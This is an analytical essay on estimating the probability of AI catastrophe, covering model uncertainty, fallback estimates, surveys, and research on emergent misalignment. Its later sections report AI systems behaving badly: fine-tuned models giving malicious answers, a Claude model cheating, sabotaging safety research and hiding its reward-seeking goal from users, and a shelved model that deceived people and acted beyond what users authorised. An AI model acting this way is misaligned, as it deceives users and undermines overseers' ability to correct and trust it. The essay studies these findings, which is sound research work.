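Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, uses an example closer to AI. He could not predict any of Garry Kasparov's chess moves, but he could predict that Kasparov would beat a lesser grandmaster. Likewise, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but can be confident of arriving. One commenter compared this to a thermostat, which makes a room's temperature predictable even if nobody knows when the heating will come on.

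Chess engines make the point with numbers. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the rating of the engine Stockfish as 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is D points weaker should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. For a gap of 818 points, this is about 0.009, so even the best human player ever should expect less than one point in a hundred games. Stockfish is not better than people at everything in chess, and it misjudges some positions that a person can easily see are drawn. It wins anyway.

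A forecaster who cannot say how AI would defeat humanity may still have good grounds for thinking that it would. Every specific game of chess is unlikely, but Stockfish wins almost every game against an amateur. Similarly, a thousand separate routes to catastrophe with a probability of 0.05% each would add up to 50%. This defeats one version of Cowen's argument, which is that every specific scenario is unlikely.

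Such predictions still require another kind of knowledge. People know the lottery's odds because they know how the draw works, and they know how ice behaves from long experience and physics. Yudkowsky says he can predict Kasparov's victory because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and how well he plays. The visitor has to know that the friend wants to get them to the airport, plans well and knows the city. A passenger who knows that a driver is excellent, but not where the driver wants to go, can predict only that the driver will get there.

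The evidence that AI systems are skilled is now strong and growing, but the evidence about their goals is much poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares try to do without evidence about goals by making the small-target argument that almost every goal is bad for people. They also argue that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This second argument applies only to a system that pursues goals consistently over a long time, and nobody has shown that training produces such systems.

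The rules of chess also make one player's win the other's loss and give both sides the same starting pieces, but neither has to be true of people and AI. A much more skilful player can overcome some disadvantage, as when the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down. But an ordinary club player can usually beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen. In a conflict with AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, factories and armies, and nobody knows whether a more capable AI could overcome that advantage. A chess engine can only make moves the rules allow, but a very capable AI might find options that people had not considered.

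The chess comparison therefore supports a conditional forecast. If an AI system is far more capable than people, has aims that conflict with their survival and has enough access to pursue those aims, people will probably lose, and not knowing how they would lose is little reason to doubt this. An unconditional forecast of catastrophe also needs evidence that those conditions will hold.

### Near-certainty and substantial probability

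In an online discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant distinguished people who think the risk is extremely high from people who think it is medium-sized. Arguments from ignorance affect the two groups very differently.

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% has to be confident that nothing will prevent it. Suppose that there are five ways in which things might turn out well. Training might instil decent goals, or produce systems that never pursue long-term plans. Clear warnings might come in time, interpretability might become good enough to catch dangerous systems, or governments might stop development. If each has an independent 10% chance of averting catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is

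0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If the five hopes are independent, each can have only about a 1% chance of success for the probability of catastrophe to reach 95%. They are probably not independent, and if each had a 10% chance and they all succeeded or failed together, the probability of catastrophe would be 90%. But a person who stresses how little anyone understands about training can hardly claim to know that every one of these hopes is almost certain to fail, because that would require detailed knowledge of AI that they say nobody has.

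Very low estimates have the same difficulty. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.4% is 99.6% sure it will not happen. If there are five independent ways for it to happen, their probabilities can average only about 0.08%. It was easier to be that sure in 2022, when many forecasters thought very powerful AI was probably a long way off. A forecaster who no longer thinks so needs reasons to believe such systems will be safe. Cowen's agnosticism cannot provide them, because it applies to good futures as much as bad ones.

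Ignorance is compatible with estimates of 5% or 30% but does not justify any particular estimate. Commenters made the same distinction in response to Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), which defended the idea that an AI might improve itself from below human ability to far above it within days. One objected that Yudkowsky kept treating arguments that this was possible as proof that it was inevitable. Another put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world in this way below 1%, but added that even a 1% risk is serious.

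## How doubt about one's own reasoning moves a risk estimate

Someone who has argued their way to a risk estimate of 95%, or of 0.4%, may still doubt the argument. This doubt is called model uncertainty, and it applies to long arguments for safety as well as for danger. People often use it to lower high estimates of AI risk, because it seems unwise to trust a long argument about systems that nobody understands. A simple formula gives its effect on both high and low estimates.

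### The formula and the particle colliders

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors may have made a mistake, so their figure is really the chance of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X. It can happen with the argument sound or with the argument unsound, and these possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add up. Each is the chance that the argument is in that condition multiplied by the chance of X given that condition:

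P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound).

P(X given unsound) is the fallback probability, which a person would give X if their main argument turned out to be unsound. If the report puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the fallback probability is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

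A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

Physicists had already met the problem at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Safety reviewers answered that the Moon has survived similar collisions, caused by cosmic rays, for about five billion years. Playing devil's advocate, Kent (2000) pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the reviewers had relied on the Moon's iron. If only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold could make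 strangelets, the Moon's survival would set no useful limit on the risk. In general, claiming a bound of one in a million requires at least that much confidence in every hypothesis behind it.

Another team used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate.

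The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the argument that it was safe. As with past inventions, nobody would be left to record a disaster, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. But when they corrected for this, their bound on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always raise the risk estimate, because the estimate also depends on what other evidence is available.

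Separate arguments for the same conclusion make it more reliable, because they may not all fail together. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. They added that lasting ones could be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge, which seems unlikely, and that if those were dangerous, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues admired this reasoning but did not think it was enough. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case was only 1 in 10,000, the probability of destroying the Earth given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They doubted that anyone could defend such a low figure without a further argument.

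Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about one's own reasoning can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. It raises the estimate in their examples because practically any estimate one would use if the reasoning were wrong is higher than one in a billion. They point out that doubt lowers extremely high estimates for the same reason.

### An optimist and a pessimist with the same doubt

Both situations arise with AI. Suppose an optimist has an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, a pessimist has one that puts it at 99%, and each thinks their own argument is 80% likely to be sound. If both have a fallback of 10%, the optimist should end up at

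0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2.1%,

and the pessimist at

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% = 81.2%.

With a fallback of 90%, the second term in each sum becomes 18% instead of 2%:

| Fallback | Optimist, starting at 0.1% | Pessimist, starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 81.2% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 97.2% |

In every case the person moves a fifth of the way from their original estimate to the fallback. Doubt therefore raises any estimate below the fallback and lowers any estimate above it. Telling someone "you might be wrong" doesn't by itself give them a reason to worry more or less, because it leaves open what they should believe if they are wrong.

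Doubt changes the optimist's estimate of catastrophe proportionally more than the pessimist's. A modest fallback estimate of 10% multiplies the optimist's estimate by about 21, and the optimist would have to be about 91% sure of the argument to stay below 1% with that fallback. The pessimist's estimate falls by less than a fifth, from 99% to 81.2%, although the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1% to 18.8%, which is nearly as large a multiple as the optimist's.

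However, no choice of fallback will make these two people agree. At 80% trust, with a fallback anywhere from 0 to 100%, the optimist ends up between 0.08% and 20.1% and the pessimist between 79.2% and 99.2%. A critic who accepts a 10% fallback and wants to get the pessimist below 50% has to show that the pessimist's argument is less than about 45% likely to be sound. General remarks about human fallibility probably won't show that, so the critic will have to find a flaw in the argument.

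### What to fall back on

A fallback of 50% would put the optimist at 10.1% and the pessimist at 89.2%. It looks neutral, but it has the same defect as the rule for unknown statements in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which gives conflicting answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. It also leaves out the good deal that a person who gives up one argument about AI still knows about machines, companies and governments.

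*Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends starting from zero, since humanity has never gone extinct. If the starting probability were exactly zero, no evidence could raise it, because updating multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. A starting probability close to zero is easier to defend, but one has to specify how close.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to get such numbers from past cases. One set consists of inventions that might have seemed threatening. The calculation begins as if people had already seen half an extinction and half a survival, so after n inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

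0.5 / (n + 1).

Ten harmless inventions give a risk estimate of 4.5%, and a hundred give 0.5%. The weighted average of the versions Freitas-Groff tried is 3.94%. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that this figure depends heavily on which inventions count as threatening and, because the data contain no extinctions, on the starting assumption.

Another set covers what happened to existing species when a more capable one arrived, including the large animals that died out soon after people reached their habitats and the island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. The extinction rates range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. A reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that the fate of other human species is a closer parallel. Freitas-Groff had looked into it and found the true rate very unclear, but probably similar to the rate for species in general. That is far below the figure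 of about 100% that Alexander gave in his game of reference class tennis.

For recognised threats such as asteroids and supernovae, the average chance of human extinction is only about 0.005%. Freitas-Groff finds that all these cases support a starting probability of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one weighs and combines them. With 80% trust in their own reasoning, the optimist ends up at 0.08% or 3.4%, and the pessimist at 79.2% or 82.5%. Moving from the lowest starting probability to the highest therefore raises the optimist's estimate roughly fortyfold but barely changes the pessimist's. If catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control, the starting probability should be higher, since it is easier to lose control than to go extinct.

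Many people would rather rely on expert opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. If the optimist falls back on the median, their estimate becomes about 1.1%, and if they use the mean, it becomes 3.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two opposed camps of experts, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and another that regards it as an uncontrollable agent, so few experts may believe an average of the two views. Experts also have no standard method for making such estimates, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, so it is hard to tell what an average of them measures.

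Other people's opinions still have some value. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two separate credences. Someone might put a claim at 80% on their own reading of the evidence, but at 60% once they take account of what equally well-informed people think. This is a sensible way to allow for one's own mistakes, provided the other people are not making the same ones. If researchers reached a 5% risk estimate by the same reasoning as the optimist, a flaw in that reasoning would undermine their estimate too.

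Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independence. Kauk put the survey question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect published polls and other training data, so the models' agreement may add very little evidence beyond the polls.

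A further problem with all these candidates is that the formula requires the probability of catastrophe given that a particular argument has failed, and that probability depends on how the argument failed. If an optimist's argument fails because training turns out to produce hidden hostile goals, the danger is greater than someone who had never heard the argument would think. It is smaller if a pessimist's argument fails because training reliably produces decent goals. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore reasonably have different fallback estimates. An average over past cases is a good substitute only if the argument's failure gives no evidence about which way it was wrong.

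### Whether most surprises are bad

Pessimists sometimes say that their fallback estimate is high too. In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Langosco sketches how a person might lower their estimate of extinction risk from 99% to 90%. Almost every detailed scenario this person can imagine ends in extinction, so their model gives 99%. They admit that the model is almost certainly wrong, but take little comfort in this because "almost all surprises are bad". If safety researchers are mistaken about what the first very capable AI will be like, they will have prepared for the wrong thing. But some surprises could help, such as faster progress in interpretability, wider acceptance of the risks among AI researchers, or regulation that delays the most dangerous systems by ten years. In the sketch, the total chance that such surprises prevent extinction is about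 10%.

Doubt lowers a risk estimate of 99% even though most surprises are bad, because a bad surprise can raise the estimate by only one point, while a good one can lower it by almost 99. For example, if nine surprises in ten make catastrophe certain and the tenth prevents it, the probability is 90%. Langosco accepts that doubt should generally lower an estimate that high, and objects only to lowering it a great deal.

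The fallback this implies depends on how far the person trusts the model. Moving from 99% to 90% requires a fallback of 54% at 80% trust and 81% at 50% trust. If the model had only a 10% chance of being sound, which is one way to read "almost certainly wrong", the fallback would have to be about 89%. But a wrong model can still be sound, because Ord and colleagues ask only whether a theory is adequate for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is in many situations despite being false. A pessimist's model might be wrong about dates, companies and methods but right that people lose control.

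The claim that most surprises are bad is plausible when someone is wrong about a safety plan in which every part has to work, but less plausible when they are wrong about the assumptions that imply AI is dangerous in the first place. A commenter on Langosco's post compared the situation to worrying about a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. The main doubt is whether anyone can make or store the chemical and whether it reacts at all, not whether someone could defuse the bomb. Very powerful AI might similarly prove impossible to build, lack lasting goals, or be easy to align. The first possibility has become much less likely since the comment, but the other two remain open.

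Surprises so far have been both good and bad. Another commenter observed that five years earlier, hardly anyone on the forum would have believed that advanced AI might think in readable English sentences. That was a good surprise for overseers. Bad surprises include emergent misalignment and, more recently, leading models whose written reasoning is harder to monitor.

Langosco also claims that, for someone who starts near zero, 90% confidence is not much harder to reach than 10%. This seems wrong. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 111 to reach 10%, and further evidence that multiplies them by 81 to reach 90%. The formula gives a similar result. If the fallback is close to zero, an argument that yields 99% needs to be only about 10% likely to be sound to support an overall estimate of 10%, but about 91% likely to be sound to support one of 90%.

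### Doubt about each step of a scenario

A person can trust the structure of an argument and still be unsure of the numbers in it. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates claims that such doubt makes AI much less worrying. The essay won a third prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

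Bates took six steps to catastrophe from Carlsmith's report and asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each one was, given the steps before it. The steps were that people would have strong incentives to build and use very capable AI, that aligned systems would be harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, that nobody would deliberately direct the AI to cause the catastrophe, that it would meet situations that let it do great damage, that it would go on to disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the survey's average answers gives

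0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 18.7%.

But the individual answers varied widely. Bates therefore had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Low results are common because a single low answer brings down the whole product and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise it.

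Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To find it, one converts each of the 5,000 results into odds, multiplies them together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the answer back into a probability. Very small results lower this kind of average much more than they lower an ordinary mean.

The overall probability cannot be 1.6% if the runs represent the worlds we might be living in, because the 5% of runs with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5% by themselves. Bates suggests that a simple average would be perhaps around 15%, and a critic of the essay put it at 9.65%, both several times the headline figure.

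Suppose, in a smaller example, that there are only two steps, and for each of them half the experts say 10% and half say 90%. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 12.5%, and the ordinary mean is 25%. Imagine 400 planets, with a hundred at each of these four levels of risk. About 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of them will suffer a catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know which planet they are on should therefore put the risk at 25%, even though three-quarters of the planets are safer than that.

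Multiplying the average answers, 50% × 50%, gives the same mean. This holds whenever the steps are independent, so being unsure about each step lowers the median but not the probability of catastrophe. If the steps are linked, so that the answers are either both 10% or both 90%, the mean rises to 41%. Bates warns that the method fails when steps are correlated.

The method works better in its original use, a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why nobody has detected aliens. If a coin toss had decided between ten billion alien civilisations and none, the average number would be five billion, but the chance of an empty sky would be 50%, so nobody should be surprised by one. The average number is misleading here because the question is whether there are any civilisations, not how many. The 50% is also an ordinary mean, taken over the chance of an empty sky in each case (0% and 100%).

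Geometric means are easier to justify when someone is pooling different people's forecasts of the same event, and Bates's data came from a survey. But most runs combine answers from several people, so they don't represent any one person's forecast. Bates says the spread of results matters more than the 1.6%, and this part of the essay is convincing. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which is very valuable. The most useful question appears to be whether people could contain a misaligned system, because its answers best separated low-risk runs from high-risk ones. Self-described experts put the chance that such a system would disempower humanity at 75.9%, compared with 57% for all respondents.

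The result also depends on treating catastrophe as requiring six steps. If survival required six steps instead, and people gave the same answers about those, the same method would produce a 1.6% chance of survival. Bates found only one suitable model and lists this as a limitation. Ord and colleagues' formula is meant for this kind of doubt about a model. Someone who was 80% confident in the 1.6% estimate for catastrophe and had a fallback estimate of 10% would end up at about 3.3%, about twice as high.

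### Giving a range instead of a number

Someone with this much doubt about which number to use might refuse to pick one. Some philosophers hold that a person with thin evidence should have a range of probabilities, say 1% to 30%, and should update every probability in the range when new evidence arrives. Unlike a single number, a range can show how exact the evidence allows a person to be. Someone might give 50% to heads both for a coin they have tested thousands of times and for a bent coin they have never seen, but they have good reason to be so exact only about the first coin.

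*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the more moderate view that a single probability of extinction can be informative if its time horizon, its assumptions about how people will use AI, its evidence and its definition of the outcome are clear. Even without a precise figure, researchers can ask which assumptions matter most and which safeguards would work under all plausible assumptions.

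Stating a risk as a range of probabilities is honest, but it makes decisions harder. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5%. Someone whose range is 1% to 30% can't tell whether to buy it, because it is worth buying at 30% but not at 1%. If they accept any choice that is best for some probability in the range, both buying and refusing are acceptable. If they instead judge each option by its worst expected result, they will act as if the probability were 30%, which may be the figure they are least able to defend. They also have to justify two numbers instead of one.

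In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga described how someone who gives a claim a range of probabilities, rather than a single one, might turn down a certain gain. Suppose the range is 10% to 80%. The person is offered a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, then a second bet that wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first bet has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. A cautious person might therefore turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

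Some decisions do not require a full estimate of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of catastrophe a well-meaning planner should accept in exchange for faster economic growth, rather than predicting that probability. People who cannot agree on a number may still agree that it is above or below such a threshold. The pessimist would take the precaution that is worthwhile above a 5% risk, whatever the fallback. The optimist would take it with a fallback of 90%, which puts the risk at 18.1%, but not with a fallback of 10%, which puts it at 2.1%.

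## Whether better understanding has raised or lowered concern

Research could narrow these wide ranges, but nobody can coherently expect it to raise or lower their own estimate on average. This applies both to optimists, who often expect AI to look less frightening once people understand it, and to pessimists, who expect researchers to keep uncovering new dangers, though either group may turn out to be right.

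### Why today's estimate already allows for tomorrow's news

Suppose a researcher's credence in catastrophe is 20%, and a study will soon report whether leading models hide plans from their overseers. The researcher sees a 25% chance that the study finds such plans, which would raise their credence to 50%. If it finds none, their credence has to fall to 10%, because

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

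In general, for any result E that a study might produce,

P(catastrophe) = P(E) × P(catastrophe given E) + P(not E) × P(catastrophe given not E).

Ord and colleagues split the probability in the same way, into cases where an argument is sound and cases where it is unsound. Today's credence therefore equals the average of the credences a person might hold tomorrow, weighted by their likelihood. A researcher who expected the study to leave them at 12% on average should move to 12% now.

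Rises and falls need not be equally likely. In the example, the study will probably be reassuring, but the 75% chance of a 10-point fall is balanced by the 25% chance of a 30-point rise. Someone who worries about a rare hidden flaw should therefore expect mostly good news, but can stay just as worried until it arrives.

Research can also reduce the danger, for instance by helping developers fix their models, but anyone who expects those fixes should already have allowed for them in the 20%. The theorem also assumes that people respond to evidence as they should. Todd's review found that most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. Someone who has to revise an estimate in the same direction every year should probably make the next revision now.

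Ignorance alone is therefore not evidence in either direction. The researcher stays at 20% until someone does the study. The fact that capability has outrun understanding is evidence, because things could have gone the other way. In his 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

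Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if understanding arrives before very powerful AI and at 20% if it arrives afterwards. If they think both equally likely, their overall estimate is 12.5%. Learning that powerful AI will come first should raise it to 20%. Someone who had always expected that would already be at 20%, so another model that nobody can explain would give them no further reason to worry. The 5% and 20% also depend on how much understanding safety requires, which is disputed.

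### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

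The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, describes the control experiments in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The misalignment disappeared when the team removed the flaws from the code. It also mostly disappeared when the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so the model seemed to be learning from the deception of the user rather than from the bad code itself.

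Later experiments produced the same effect with other training material. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, measured over 168 prompts on other subjects.

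Anthropic made the set-up more realistic by letting a Claude model learn to cheat on coding tasks during something close to its normal training. According to Evans, the model developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding and tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user it wanted to be helpful. Evans also mentions models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, however harmful, to measure dangerous abilities. These models also became somewhat malicious, which Anthropic had not intended.

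Other results make the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. They compared each model trained on flawed code with a copy trained on sound code, to rule out damage that any fine-tuning can cause. The misalignment tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But susceptibility rose with size, and both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion weights, which is less reassuring about future systems.

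Some of the lower misalignment rates may not mean much. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that models trained on harmless but unusual preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time when the preferences were aesthetic and 4.5% when they were scatological. Earlier work had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. Either harmless data can also make models malicious, which would be more worrying, or almost any fine-tuning produces a few percent of odd answers that the scoring wrongly counts as misaligned. Scoring errors of that size could not explain rates around 30%.

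Most researchers did not expect the effect. Evans knows of no theory that predicted it, and respondents to a small survey by his team, who were not told the result, did not expect it either. In an online discussion, one pessimist said they would have predicted exactly this sort of thing five years earlier, because they expected training to generalise in all kinds of crazy ways. But that expectation would fit almost any strange result, so this one is only slight evidence for it.

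How much such a surprise should change someone's mind depends on how much more it surprised optimists than pessimists. Someone with a 20% credence that ordinary training tends to produce dangerous goals should raise it to about 38% if they would have given the result a 10% chance on that view and a 4% chance otherwise. If they would have given it chances of 5% and 4%, they should raise their credence only to about 24%, because the result was nearly as unexpected on the pessimistic view as on the optimistic one. The result does count clearly against confident predictions that a model trained on a narrow task would change only in narrow ways.

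### What researchers found inside the models

Interpretability researchers have since explained part of this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after the bad training. They tested the top thousand by turning each one up or down and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original model give malicious responses, and turning it down suppressed such responses in the fine-tuned models.

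Among the models the team examined, the features' activity on a single prompt was also enough to distinguish the misaligned models from the others. In some cases the team could use the toxic persona feature to detect a harmful training procedure before their behavioural tests found anything wrong. People hope interpretability will find this sort of hidden problem, although the researchers knew which behaviour to look for because Betley and colleagues had already seen it in models' outputs.

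In one of the field's more reassuring results, the same study found that a model that had learned to write flawed code no longer gave misaligned answers in the team's tests after further training on 200 harmless examples. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adjusted individual features in four open models. They could make well-behaved models misaligned up to 62% of the time, or bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If that holds up, developers could check for some of this risk before fine-tuning.

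Vetter and colleagues also traced the features to documents of the kind models learn from, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view that bad behaviour in AI systems is human rather than alien. It also gives some hope that good behaviour generalises broadly, since a model that has learned what villains are like has presumably learned what decent people are like too. The Claude model whose goal was to get as much reward as possible fits this picture less well.

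However, the 200-example repair may be less complete than it looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python code, like the answers in the flawed examples, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% flawed code, it was still 22.3%.

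In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Models trained on the flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code.

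Dubiński and colleagues still think such repairs are worth making, because they also reduce misbehaviour when the cue is present. But a developer who made one and reran the standard tests would have concluded that the model was safe. Real training data is also a mixture, and a developer who doesn't know which bad examples it contains won't know which cues to test.

On balance, this research should lower concern about emergent misalignment, because it gives developers better ways to handle it than they had in early 2025. But it should raise concern about similar failures that nobody has found yet, at least for people who used to think ordinary tests would reveal them.

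### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The most consequential finding of 2026 about a single model came from observing its behaviour. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and the other on reporting its own actions during a task.

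Testers could see the problem with Astra 6.1 without knowing how the model worked, so opacity does not prevent people from learning that a system is unsafe. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI deserves a fair bit of credit for the decision to scrap the model. It is good news that the tests caught the problem before release. It is also mildly good news that the model failed them openly, because a model that could recognise every test and had a reason to pass would have done so.

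But a newer model was more deceptive than an older one from the same company, which is some evidence against the argument that OpenAI's models have become steadily easier to control since GPT-1. By the theorem, anyone who would have found a pass reassuring has to treat the failure as a reason for more concern. Test scores also do not explain why the model deceived people. If developers retrain such a model and it then passes, they need other evidence to tell whether they have removed the tendency or confined it to situations the tests don't cover, as happened in the experiments with flawed code.

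### Whether people who know more worry more

If learning about AI risk tended to reveal real danger, well-informed people might be more worried than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academic researchers. Participants rated their knowledge of four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how much they agreed with nine statements about risk.

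Participants who knew the safety concepts were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those who were at least fairly familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, only 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Only 21% of participants were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Familiarity with this concept had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

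If anything, knowledge of machine learning showed the opposite pattern, with the most concerned participants slightly less familiar with its concepts than the rest. Neither list measured mechanistic understanding, since someone can know what instrumental convergence means, or how logistic regression works, without being able to explain anything a language model does.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI could be choosing to read that research, a self-selection like the one Narayanan and Kapoor suspected among forecasters. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety.

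Safety researchers, who made up 9.3% of the sample, could produce much of the correlation even if no one had learned anything from the arguments. On a five-point scale, their agreement that people overstate the risks was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.2 even if familiarity was unrelated to people's answers within each group.

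Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the overall level of concern is uncertain too. In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If only half of the people contacted believed this, but they were three times as likely to reply as the others, 75% of respondents would still agree.

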